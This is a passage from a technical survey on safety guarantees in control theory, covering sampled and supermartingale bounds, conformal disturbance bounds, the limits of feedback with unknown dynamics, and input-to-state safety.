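With confidence at least 1 − δ, a new disturbance then satisfies the growth condition with probability at least 1 − ε from every certified state. The system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The exponent K includes only the steps needed to reach S, because no disturbance in W can push the state out of S afterwards. "PAC" in the title stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ measures the "probably" and ε the "approximately". With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and 15 coefficients, the formula requires about 1,500 samples.

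This can certify much more of the safe set than a worst-case proof. In one test system, the disturbance lies between −1 and 1, but its standard deviation is only about 0.07, so values near the limits almost never occur. The largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the safe set, while the sampling method certifies about 87% of the safe set with weaker guarantees. The guarantee is 97% for states that need one step to reach S, 86% for those that need five and 63% for those that need fifteen. Across nine test systems, the region certified as permanently safe with probability at least 80% was always larger than the region from either worst-case method. In a system with six state variables, it grew from 6.5% of the safe set to 19%.

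The method requires knowing W, though not the distribution of the disturbances. If the real noise sometimes exceeds W, then S may not be invariant, and the guarantee no longer holds over an infinite horizon. Another of the test systems uses Student t noise cut off at ±0.5, and the proof that the state never leaves S depends on that cut-off. No number of samples can establish the cut-off, because a value beyond it may not have occurred yet. The method also assumes independent disturbances, which excludes a gust that lasts for many steps.

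### Bounding the risk over a finite horizon

When the noise has no limit, the designer can aim for a low probability of exit over N steps. The standard tool is the *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never greater than its present value. An example is the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. *Ville's inequality* states that if a supermartingale starts at Z₀ and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever exceeds λ is at most Z₀/λ. If the gambler starts with one coin and cannot borrow, the probability of ever having more than 100 coins is therefore at most 1%.

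To apply this to safety, take a barrier function h that is negative outside the safe set and never exceeds some number B. Suppose that from every safe state the controller can keep the expected next value of h at or above αh, for some α between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition from the first section with an expected value in place of a worst case. Now define, at each step k up to N,

Z_k = B − αᴺ⁻ᵏ h(x_k)

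and freeze Z at its current value if the state leaves the safe set.

- Z is never negative, because h is at most B and αᴺ⁻ᵏ is at most 1.
- Z is a supermartingale. The expected value of h may fall by a factor of α in one step, but the factor in front of it grows by 1/α, so their product does not fall on average.
- If the state leaves the safe set, h is negative, so Z exceeds B.

By Ville's inequality, the probability of leaving within N steps is at most Z₀/B, or

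1 − αᴺ h(x₀)/B

Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025) give the bound in this form in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*. The underlying method goes back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of h. One choice in the one-variable example with Gaussian noise is h(x) = 1 − x², with a controller that steers x as close to zero as it can. From x = 0, the expected next value of x² is the variance of the noise, 0.04, so α = 0.96. Over 100 steps from x = 0, the bound on the exit probability is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, while the true probability is about 0.01%.

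Using x¹⁶ instead of x² gives a much tighter bound. Under the same controller, the expected value of x¹⁶ rises by at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ per step from anywhere in the safe set. Therefore x¹⁶ plus 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ for each remaining step is a non-negative supermartingale, and it exceeds 1 if the state leaves the set. The probability of an exit within N steps from x = 0 is then at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ × N, which is 0.13% for 100 steps. The bound is tighter because ordinary movements near the centre barely change x¹⁶, whereas they change x² enough to loosen its bound with every step. Fushimi and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by transforming h in a similar way.

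This proof also relies on the tail of the distribution. If w follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a Gaussian, the expected value of w¹⁶ is infinite, so the sixteenth-power argument gives no bound.

Cosner and colleagues turned the expected-value condition into a safety filter. Many filters evaluate h at the expected next state because this is easier than computing the expected value of h. For a concave function such as 1 − x², this overstates safety. In the example, the value at the expected state is too high by 0.04, the variance of the noise. Before comparing controls, Cosner and colleagues' filter subtracts a correction derived from the variance and the curvature of h.

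They tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. They estimated the mean and variance of the disturbance from 15 minutes of simulated walking. In 50 trials per controller, the corrected filter produced fewer and smaller departures from the path than a standard filter or no filter, but did not eliminate them. In another simulation, of a point mass in a square, their theoretical bound greatly overstated the observed failure rate. They also point out that the theory assumes an exactly known noise distribution, which 15 minutes of data cannot provide, especially in the tail.

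Similar bounds exist for systems that move continuously. In *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan let the supermartingale include a factor that changes with time. For a system that tends to return to its centre, this gives a bound on the probability of being in the unsafe region at a particular time, and the bound falls exponentially the later that time is.

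### A theorem that promised too much

In continuous time, failure no longer seems certain. If noise can move the state only gradually, a controller that reacts instantly could push harder and harder as the state nears the edge. A 2021 paper, *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems*, included a theorem stating that the system stays safe at all times with probability 1 if the expected rate of change of h is at least −h whenever h is positive. At least five later papers relied on this theorem.

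*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves the theorem with a simple counterexample. A particle moves by Brownian motion (pure random motion) with no control, and is safe while its position x is at least zero. Let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. The theorem therefore implies that if the particle starts at a positive position, its position never becomes negative. But its position at any later time is normally distributed around its starting point, so it is negative with positive probability.

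The error in the proof was in its induction. The proof divided time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, and showed that a property was preserved over each interval between crossings. This covers all of time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely many times, so in the counterexample all the crossing times coincide, and even infinitely many induction steps don't get past that instant.

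So and colleagues also found a condition that does guarantee safety with probability 1. Let σ² be the rate at which noise adds variance to h. Near the edge, the inward push on h has to grow at least about as fast as σ²/h, which becomes infinite as h approaches zero. This requires unlimited control, but the push must also grow fast enough. If the push divided by σ² grows like 1/√h, it becomes infinite at the edge, but the state still has a positive chance of reaching the edge. If the ratio is γ/h, the state never reaches the edge when γ is at least ½.

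No real controller meets these conditions. Motors have a maximum force, and a computer acts at discrete times, so noise accumulates between actions. The system then behaves like the one-variable example, where even unlimited control left p at 5.7 × 10⁻⁷.

### Estimating the bound from data

An engineer who knows neither the limit nor the distribution can try to estimate a bound from past disturbances. The usual method in recent work is *conformal prediction*, which turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one:

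1. Record n errors, such as the differences between where a model predicted the state would be and where it was.
2. Choose a miss rate α and sort the errors by size.
3. Use the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.

The next error then lies within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. The method assumes only that the old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is. Exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 errors, so in the example it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

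The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over new errors. With 99 errors, the true coverage of a particular bound typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but the required position must not exceed n, so α must be at least 1/(n + 1). A bound that fails at most once in a million steps therefore needs at least 999,999 recorded errors.

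### From one step to many

With 95% coverage, the disturbance at any one step stays within the bound with probability 95%. If misses (disturbances outside the bound) are independent, all of the next 100 disturbances stay within it with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If misses are not independent, that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. It is 95% if all the misses fall in the same 5% of runs, and 0 if every run of 100 steps contains exactly five.

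There are two ways to get a guarantee for a whole run. One is to divide the total allowed miss rate by the number of steps. For a total of 5% over 100 steps, each step needs a bound with a miss rate of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 recorded errors. The other is to record whole runs and apply the method to the largest error in each. This takes at least 19 runs, each as long as the run to be covered. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses the second approach, and its guarantee holds throughout a fixed period.

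Both repairs make the bound larger, possibly too large to use. In the one-variable example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, an engineer with plenty of data would get a 95% bound of 0.39 for one step. The whole interval ±1 is invariant for W = 0.39, so the engineer has a guarantee that holds at each step with probability 95%. Extending it to 100 steps by either method raises the bound to about 0.7. No invariant set exists for bounds above 0.5, so neither method can guarantee invariance over 100 steps.

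The largest usable bound, 0.5, holds for 100 steps in a row with probability only 29%. By the supermartingale argument, the same system stays in the safe set for 100 steps with probability at least 99.87%. The learned bound gives a much weaker guarantee because the proof treats every disturbance above it as a failure, although most of them leave the state well inside the safe set. The supermartingale argument accounts for the state's position, but it requires the disturbance distribution, which conformal prediction was meant to make unnecessary.

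*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) uses conformal bounds to help a simulated ball-balancing robot avoid moving obstacles. The planner predicts each obstacle's path over the next 2.5 seconds in 25 steps and enlarges the obstacle by the conformal bound for each step. Vu and Nguyen calibrated the bounds on 4,000 predictions from 200 recorded paths, with a target coverage of 90%. On new data, coverage at individual steps was close to the target, ranging from 89.3% to 91.0%. The bound grew from 1.7 centimetres for the present position to 61 centimetres at 2.5 seconds. Vu and Nguyen note that the guarantee applies to each step separately, and that covering all 25 together would require larger bounds. In 30 random crossings, enlarging the obstacles eliminated the collisions that had occurred without it. In an endless run around a closed path, collisions still occurred, but less often.

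Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, estimated a bound while a real robot arm was moving. Their safety filter requires a limit on how fast the disturbance can change, so it estimates a 90% bound from a sliding window of recent changes and updates it 1,000 times per second. In a test with a virtual wall, the arm crossed the limit with an ordinary filter and with one that estimated the disturbance but allowed no margin for error. The filter with a margin learned during motion kept the arm on the safe side and was less conservative than one with a fixed margin from earlier data.

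Liu and colleagues conclude that the arm stays in the safe set with probability at least 90%, provided the values in the window are exchangeable. But their coverage formula applies only to a single step, and at 1,000 steps per second, a 90% bound may fail 100 times per second on average. The arm probably stayed safe because most misses were small or happened far from the wall, as in the one-variable example, but the formula does not establish this.

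### What a change in conditions does

Exchangeability fails if the new errors come from different conditions. In a tracking experiment, Liu and colleagues hung a partly filled water bottle on the arm, and the disturbance began to vary much more. Just after such a change, a sliding window still contains mostly old values, so the bound is too small. Vu and Nguyen confined their simulated obstacles to an arena, which changed how the obstacles moved. They had to calibrate again, and the bound at 2.5 seconds rose from 61 to 72 centimetres. *When Environments Shift* (2026) argues more generally that calibration data from one set of conditions cannot simply be reused in another.

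A controller can itself change the model errors that its safety bound is meant to cover. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when an engineer records model errors under one controller, computes a conformal bound from them and builds it into a safety filter. The filter changes the controls, so the system visits different states, where the model may be wrong by a different amount. Because the bound was computed from the old controller's errors, it may not hold for the new one.

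In one example, a greater safety margin causes the failure. The true system obeys dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, but the model is dx/dt = u, which gets the direction of the control's effect wrong. The system is safe while x is at least zero. During calibration, the controller applies a constant u = −0.3, which increases x in the true system, so every run is safe. The resulting 90% bound on the model error is about 1.34. A filter with this margin requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which would push the state away from the edge of the safe region if the model were right, but actually pushes it over the edge. The system was safe with probability 1 during calibration but becomes unsafe with probability 1 under the filter, where the model error also exceeds the learned bound in every run.

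Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fix this by changing the controller in stages. At each stage they collect new runs under the current controller, compute a conformal bound, and add an allowance for how much the model error could grow under the next controller. A larger change to the controller requires a larger allowance. With high confidence in the calibration data, each new controller then keeps the system safe for a fixed period with probability at least 1 − α.

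The allowance depends on how sharply the true dynamics, the model and the controller can respond to changes in state and control. The engineer must know limits on these responses or estimate them from data, so the repair replaces a bound on the disturbance with a bound on how quickly the dynamics can vary. The allowance can also grow exponentially with the length of the period. The same loop arises when the disturbance is a person who reacts to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) illustrates this with a pedestrian.

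Another approach gives more weight to old data that resemble the new conditions. This can restore the guarantee if the engineer knows how much more likely each observation is under the new conditions than under the old. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that practical use has been limited because these weights are hard to compute, particularly when the data have many dimensions. Adaptive methods avoid the weights by enlarging the bound after a miss and reducing it after a success. They can bring the long-run share of misses close to a target under almost any change, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that they generally give no probability of safety for a particular run. One early miss can cause a crash even if the average miss rate is low.

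*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) combines online updating with a guarantee over several steps, but it requires two assumptions. The disturbance must not change faster than a given rate, and some control must keep the state in the safe set under every bound the method produces. In the one-variable example, the second assumption fails when the learned bound exceeds 0.5.

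## How much can feedback achieve when the dynamics themselves are unknown?

Some methods for learning a bound from data need a limit on how sharply the true dynamics vary from one state to another. In *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, Xie and Guo (2000) assumed that nothing else is known about the dynamics and asked how large this limit can be before every controller fails. For systems with one state variable, the threshold is 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91.

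### The problem and the theorem

Their system is

next x = f(x) + u + w

The function f is unknown and may have jumps. The disturbance w is bounded in size by some W, which is also unknown. The controller can choose a control u of any size, using the whole history of states and controls. Past states are its only source of information about f, unlike in Bertsekas's problem, where the dynamics were known and a controller needed no memory.

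The *generalized Lipschitz slope* of f measures how fast f can drive distant states apart. In symbols, it is the limit, as α goes to infinity, of the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of

|f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α)

over all pairs of states x and y. If the slope is below some number ℓ, then there is a finite constant A such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ℓ|x − y| + A

for every pair. The constant A absorbs jumps and ripples, so 1.2x and 1.2x + 100 sin x both have slope 1.2. Every bounded function has slope 0, and x² has no finite slope.

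Xie and Guo proved that if L < 3/2 + √2, a single feedback law can keep the state bounded for all unknown dynamics f with slope at most L, every starting state and every bounded disturbance. If L is at or above that value, every feedback law fails for some f in the class.

If the slope is below 1, the state stays bounded without any control, because f shrinks large distances. At a slope of exactly 1, an uncontrolled state can grow to infinity, as it does when f(x) = x + 1. Feedback therefore raises the limit on the slope from 1 to 2.91. If the controller knew f, it could choose u = −f(x), which would leave next x = w whatever the slope, so the limit of 2.91 comes entirely from not knowing f.

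### The nearest-neighbour law

The feedback law that works below the threshold is simple:

1. Among the earlier states, find the one closest to the present state x. Call it y.
2. Take the state that followed y and subtract the control applied at y. This gives f(y) plus the disturbance at that step. Use it as an estimate of f(x).
3. Choose u to cancel the estimate and move the state to the midpoint between the lowest and highest states so far.

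If x is within a small chosen distance of y, the law targets the engineer's desired value instead of the midpoint. It uses neither L nor W.

The next state misses its target by f(x) − f(y) plus the difference between two disturbances. If d is the distance from x to y, the miss is at most ℓd + A + 2W. The estimate is therefore good only near states the system has already visited, so Xie and Guo chose the midpoint to keep the next state close to those states.

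A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the present state has just extended the range of visited states by d, and the range is now R wide. The nearest earlier state is then a distance d away. When distances are large, A and W hardly matter, so the next state lands within about Ld of the midpoint. It extends the range by at most Ld − R/2. Since R is the sum of all the extensions so far, the worst-case extensions follow the rule

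dₙ₊₁ = (L + ½)dₙ − L dₙ₋₁

If the first two states are one unit apart and L = 2, the successive extensions of the range are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375. The next value is negative, so the state lands inside the existing range. With L = 3, the extensions are 1, 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and they roughly double at every step from then on. The change occurs where the equation z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0 acquires real solutions greater than 1, which requires (L + ½)² ≥ 4L and gives L ≥ 3/2 + √2.

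Below the threshold, the range cannot keep growing. A bounded range can contain only finitely many states that are all at least a fixed distance apart, so eventually every new state is close to an earlier one. The distance d then tends to zero, and the state settles to within about A + 2W of its target.

### Why every law fails above the threshold

Suppose an opponent chooses each value of f only when the state reaches that point. When the state reaches a point x that lies d beyond the visited range, the slope limit allows f(x) to be anything within Ld of the value at the nearest visited state. The next state can therefore be anywhere in an interval of width 2Ld, which the controller can shift through u but cannot narrow. Its best choice is to centre the interval on the midpoint of the visited range, since any other choice lets the opponent extend the range further on one side. If the range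 has width R, the opponent can always force an extension of at least Ld − R/2, and when L is at least 2.91, these extensions grow without limit.

Joining the chosen values with straight lines gives a function with slope at most L. Because the feedback law is fixed in advance, the opponent can work out every move before the run and choose a single, unchanging f that defeats the law without any disturbance.

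This f is constructed to make one particular law fail, and a different law might control it easily. The theorem shows that every law fails for some f, but not how common such functions are.

### More state variables

The one-variable argument depends on the visited states forming an interval. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) extends the result to d state variables, each with its own control, by turning the problem into a game. At each step the controller chooses u. The opponent sees u and chooses a response r, which stands for f(x) + w, and the next state is u + r. The opponent wins if the state is unbounded and the responses are consistent with slope ℓ, meaning any two differ by at most ℓ times the distance between their states plus some finite constant. The opponent therefore chooses both the dynamics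 and the disturbance, whereas in the zero-sum games for known dynamics it chose only the disturbance.

Borel determinacy, a theorem from set theory, guarantees that one of the two players has a winning strategy. Liu shows that the winner does not depend on the starting history, so each d has one exact threshold. Below the threshold, a single law keeps the state bounded for every system in the class. At or above it, for every law and every starting state, some fixed f drives the state to infinity without any disturbance.

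The threshold never rises as d increases, and for large d it is close to 1 + (ln d)/(2d). Its exact value is known only for d = 1, but Liu's formulas give the following limits.

| State variables | Threshold slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.914 |
| 2 | at least 1.4, at most 2.914 |
| 3 | at least 1.15, at most 2.914 |
| 100 | above 1, below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | above 1, below 1.01975 |

With 1,000 variables and no other knowledge of f, feedback extends the tolerable slope beyond 1 by less than 2%.

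The opponent's strategy in high dimensions explains the decline. At each step, the opponent adds to the response a component almost perpendicular to all earlier states and responses. The controller's data contain almost no information about this component's direction, so the opponent can choose one that the control does not offset. If unused directions never ran out, the opponent could multiply the distance from the earlier states by L at every step, for any L above 1. In one dimension, the state can move only left or right, and the controller can guard against both by aiming for the middle.

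Borel determinacy shows that a successful law exists below the threshold but does not construct one. Liu also gives an explicit nearest-neighbour law, which accounts for the lower limits of 1.4 and 1.15 in the table. This law aims for the starting state instead of the midpoint, and in one dimension its guarantee covers slopes only up to 2.

Control also gets harder when the next state depends on more of the previous states. Guo's survey of this work, *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, gives an inequality for such systems. When the next state depends on the last two states, the inequality rules out control for slopes above about 1.8.

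A large system can be as easy to control as a small one if enough of its structure is known. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) considers a network whose nodes all follow the same unknown one-variable function f and influence each other through links of known strength. The threshold for the slope of f is 2.91 divided by the largest total strength of the links into any node. If that total is 1, a network of 1,000 nodes has the same threshold as a single node, because observations from every node provide information about the same f. Each node can achieve this using only data from its neighbours and the highest and lowest states in the network.

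### A known function with an unknown coefficient

The slope theorem excludes functions such as x³, which have no finite slope. A controller can handle some of these if it knows the shape of f and lacks only its coefficient. Guo considers

next x = θf(x) + u + w

where f is known and grows like xᵇ, θ is an unknown number and w is Gaussian noise. The limit is b = 4. Below it, the controller can estimate θ by least squares and cancel the estimated drift. At or above it, the state has a positive probability of growing to infinity under every feedback law, faster than exponentially.

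Since Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state out of any bounded set, success here means only that the mean square of the state stays bounded. For b < 4, the least-squares law also achieves the best possible rate of convergence. The total squared difference between the state and the unavoidable noise grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The figure of 4 follows from how errors in the estimate grow. Suppose w is typically about 1 in size. An observation at state xₙ₋₁ then determines θ to within about 1/|xₙ₋₁|ᵇ. At the next state, f multiplies this error by |xₙ|ᵇ, so

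|xₙ₊₁| ≈ (|xₙ| / |xₙ₋₁|)ᵇ

If two successive states have sizes 10 and 100, the next three sizes are 1,000, 1,000 and 1 when b = 3, and 10⁵, 10¹⁵ and 10⁵⁰ when b = 5. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a linear equation like the one for the range, and its solutions keep growing exactly when b ≥ 4.

Without noise, a single observation would reveal θ and the problem would disappear. Guo points out that with noise, the estimates of θ can converge to the true value while the state still diverges, because f amplifies the remaining errors faster than they shrink. More unknown coefficients make control harder, and for polynomials with many of them, control is generally impossible whenever the highest power is above 1.

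The limit also falls if the power is unknown. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, studies a drift of a|x|ᵇ, with the sign of x, when both a and b are unknown and the disturbance has a known bound. At any one state, a larger a can have the same effect as a larger b, so the controller must compare observations at states of different sizes. If b can lie anywhere in an interval, however short, the limit on b drops from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.60. If b belongs to a known finite list, the limit remains 4. For example, a controller can succeed if it knows that b is either 3 or 3.001, but no controller can guarantee success if b may be anywhere between them.

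### How often the controller must act

A computer that controls a continuous process takes measurements at intervals and holds its control constant in between. Guo considers dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is unknown but satisfies |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c, and the controller measures x every h seconds. Some control law keeps every such system bounded if Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, but no law does if Lh is above 7.53. *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) lowers the upper threshold to about 4.757.

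When x is large, drift alone can multiply it by up to about e^(Lh) between measurements. The guarantee therefore covers growth by a factor of up to 4, and the impossibility result begins at a factor of about 116. For L = 1 per second, a suitable law exists if measurements are taken at least once every 1.38 seconds, but not if they are taken every 4.8 seconds. The results do not settle what happens between those intervals.

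Faster sampling does not always help. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that sampled control of a system with nonlinear growth can fail under Brownian noise, even if f is known and the sampling is fast.

### What added structure makes possible

All the impossibility results concern the worst function in a class, so excluding some functions can raise the threshold. Xie and Guo show this for functions with a known symmetry. If f(−x) = f(x) for every x, observing f(x) also gives the controller f(−x). The controller can then aim for zero and consider only distances from it. The same calculation as before gives dₙ₊₁ = L(dₙ − dₙ₋₁), and the threshold for L rises from 2.91 to 4.

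Feedback can achieve much more when the unknown dynamics are linear. *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* (Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde, 2026) considers linear systems without disturbances whose coefficients lie somewhere in a known closed and bounded set. If each system in the set can be stabilised on its own, a single feedback law brings the state of every system to zero, even when the growth rates are far above 2.91.

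The law keeps a finite list of linear controllers and a prediction of how fast a measure of the state will shrink under each. When the measure does not shrink as predicted, the law switches to the next controller. Suppose next x = 2x + bu, where b is either 1 or −1. The law might first apply u = −2x. If b = 1, the next state is zero. If b = −1, it is 4x, and the law switches to u = 2x, which brings the state to zero one step later. Shakouri and colleagues prove that for some sets of systems, neither a linear law nor a law without memory can succeed.

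These laws all rely on the dynamics staying the same, so that old observations remain informative. Guo gives an exact condition for one case where they change. The growth rate of a one-variable system switches at random between two known values, a₁ and a₂, and the controller cannot observe the switches directly. If the probability of a switch at each step is p, feedback can keep the mean square of the state bounded if and only if

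(a₂ − a₁)² p(1 − p) < 1

The two rates must differ by less than 2 when p = 0.5, but can differ by up to 3.3 when p = 0.1 because the rate is easier to predict. This condition depends on knowing the switching probability. In a 2019 lecture, *Feedback and Uncertainty*, Guo warned that systems with their own objectives may not fit the traditional framework of control theory or game theory.

### Boundedness and safety

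The slope theorems guarantee that the state stays within some finite bound, but Liu notes that this bound may depend on the starting state, the system and the disturbance. A robust control-invariant set gives a stronger guarantee, because it keeps the state inside a safe set that the engineer chose in advance.

In Xie and Guo's class, no controller can guarantee that the state stays inside a bounded safe set for even one step. Adding a constant to f does not change its slope, so f may send the starting state anywhere, and the controller has to choose its first control without knowing where.

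The controller may be unable to guarantee safety even when it knows much more. In the one-variable example, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and the true dynamics are f(x) = 1.2x. Suppose the controller knows only that f(0) = 0 and that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ 1.2|x − y|, with no added constant. If the system starts at x = 0.9, f(0.9) can be anything from −1.08 to 1.08. The possible next states cover an interval 2.16 wide, but the safe set is only 2 wide, so no choice of u guarantees safety, even with unlimited force and no disturbance. Since 1.2 is far below 2.91, however, some control law still keeps the state bounded, by the theorem.

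The law in Liu's paper on unknown powers applies no control until the state first exceeds 2W in size, when the controller can infer the sign of the coefficient and a lower limit on its size. With W = 1, a coefficient of up to 2 and a power of up to 2.5, the state could jump from 2 to 2 × 2^2.5 + 1, or about 12.3, before any control is applied. Since the paper assumes a known W and a closed and bounded set of parameters, it can prove one bound on the state for all the possible systems and disturbances, given a limit on the starting state. The system is safe if every state within that bound is in the safe set, but the engineer has to accept whatever bound the proof gives.

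The theorems also assume unlimited control force. In the calculation with L = 2, the range of visited states grew from 1 unit to more than 5 before the controller contained it. In the one-variable example, the control limit of 0.6 is too weak to bring back any state beyond 3, even with known dynamics and no disturbance, because multiplying the state by 1.2 adds more than 0.6 per step there. If the state passes 3 while the controller is still learning, the controller cannot bring it back. The theorems further assume that the controller observes every state variable exactly and, in Liu's game, that it can push each one independently.

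Weaker actuators and sensors can only make the controller's task harder. The impossibility results therefore still hold for real machines, but the guarantees below the thresholds may not.

The guarantees also depend on someone supplying a bound. Xie and Guo's law needs no bound on w, but its proof assumes that the slope of f is below 2.91. No finite set of observations can confirm or refute this assumption, because with a large enough constant A, any finite set is consistent with a slope of 0. Xie and Guo argue that few practical systems are complete black boxes, so engineers usually know something about f beforehand. For a motor or a chemical process, that knowledge may come from physical laws.

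## Can a guarantee weaken gradually instead of failing at once?

A bound on the disturbance may turn out to be too small, whether an engineer assumed it or estimated it from data. In the one-variable example, the next state is 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 0.6, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Suppose the controller was designed for disturbances up to W = 0.45, for which the largest invariant interval is ±0.75. The state is at the edge, x = 0.75, when a single disturbance of 0.6 arrives. Even with the strongest correction, u = −0.6, the next state is 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.9, which is safe but outside the invariant interval.

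The outcome now depends on the later disturbances. If they stay at 0.45, the state moves to 0.93, 0.966 and then 1.009, leaving the safe set on the third step. If they drop to 0.3, it moves to 0.78 and then to 0.636, which is back inside the interval. From 0.9, the controller can keep the state safe forever if no later disturbance exceeds 0.42.

The original proof does not distinguish between these cases. It shows that the state is always safe if every disturbance is at most 0.45. Once a disturbance exceeds 0.45, that statement is true whatever the system does. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) objects to specifications of this form and instead requires that minor violations of an assumption cause only minor failures. It uses a temporal logic with five grades of truth. A condition that should always hold gets the top grade if it never fails and the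 next grade if it fails only finitely many times. The lower grades are for conditions that hold infinitely often, at least once, or never. The system's guarantee must reach at least the same grade as the assumption. Computing such a controller takes doubly exponential time, no worse than for ordinary temporal logic.

These grades suit a requirement such as answering requests, where the system can make up for a missed one. They are too coarse for collisions, because a car that crashes once and never again still gets the second-highest grade. A safety guarantee needs a finer measure of how badly the assumption failed. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) uses the sets generated during synthesis to calculate how much extra disturbance a finished controller tolerates. This gives a larger bound, but the guarantee still ends abruptly at that bound. Other researchers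 have replaced the fixed bound with the largest disturbance that actually occurs, the number of violations, or the total disturbance over a run.

### A region that grows with the disturbance

*Input-to-state safety* lets the region that contains the state grow with the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define it as follows. Let h be a barrier function that is zero or positive on the safe set, and let d be the largest size that the disturbance reaches during a run. The safe set is input-to-state safe if, for every d in some range, the larger set

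{ x : h(x) + γ(d) ≥ 0 }

is invariant, where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. With no disturbance, the larger set is the safe set itself. A small disturbance can push the state only slightly outside.

Their controller achieves this in continuous time with one extra term. Suppose the disturbance adds to the control, and an existing controller keeps dh/dt ≥ −λh when there is no disturbance. Let b be the rate at which one unit of control raises h. A disturbance of size d can then lower dh/dt by up to |b|d, which may be very large where b is large. Kolathaya and Ames add b to the control, which raises dh/dt by b². Completing the square gives

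dh/dt ≥ −λh + b² − |b|d = −λh + (|b| − d/2)² − d²/4 ≥ −λh − d²/4

When h has fallen to −d²/(4λ), the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further. The growth function is therefore γ(d) = d²/(4λ), which does not depend on b.

One example is the system dx/dt = −x + x²u, which is safe while x ≤ 2. Without a disturbance, it needs no control to stay safe, because x moves towards zero. But a constant disturbance of 1 added to the control input drives x from 2 to infinity in about 0.7 units of time. With h = 2 − x, the extra control is −x², and the theorem guarantees that x never exceeds 2 + d²/4 for a disturbance of size d. This bound is loose. For d = 1 it is 2.25, but x stays at or below 2. For a constant disturbance of 10 it is 27, but x settles near 3.1.

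The engineer can adjust how fast the region grows. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) divide the extra control by a number ε, which multiplies γ(d) by ε. A small ε keeps the region tight but makes the filter intervene more. They simulated a 2-kilogram, 1-metre inverted pendulum with a disturbing torque of up to 0.75 newton-metres. An ordinary safety filter let the pendulum go well outside its safe set. With ε = 0.15, the guaranteed region was about 5% wider than the safe set in every direction, and in simulation the pendulum never left the safe set. Because γ is quadratic, doubling the torque would make the region about 19% wider than the safe set. Alan and colleagues also let ε increase with h, so that the extra control is weaker well inside the safe set. This can give the same guaranteed region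 while restricting the pendulum less.

Alan and colleagues then tested the method on a full-size truck without a trailer. The model left out much of how the brakes behave, and with an ordinary filter the truck failed to keep a safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard. They measured the mismatch between the commanded and actual braking and redesigned the filter to account for it. With the new filter, the truck braked earlier and harder and kept a safe distance.

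The engineer can design such a controller without knowing d, but needs d to check whether the enlarged region contains anything dangerous. Alan and colleagues assume a bounded disturbance and call finding the bound an important step in the design. Kolathaya and Ames consider a version of their definition for disturbances of any size "less interesting", because a large disturbance can put the state far into the unsafe region. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) traces the idea back to a 2006 controller for a disturbance whose bound is unknown and can be arbitrarily large. A proof can therefore cover every finite disturbance, but for a large enough one it guarantees only that the state goes no more than a finite distance into the unsafe region.

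A limit on the control may also end the region's gradual growth as disturbances get larger. In the one-variable example without a control limit, u = −1.2x would make the next state equal to w. The interval ±d would be invariant for disturbances up to d, for any d of at least 1. At d = 1.5, the state could go at most 0.5 beyond the safe set. With the control limited to 0.6, a constant disturbance of 0.41 moves the state from 1 to 1.01, 1.022 and 1.036, and the state keeps growing without bound.

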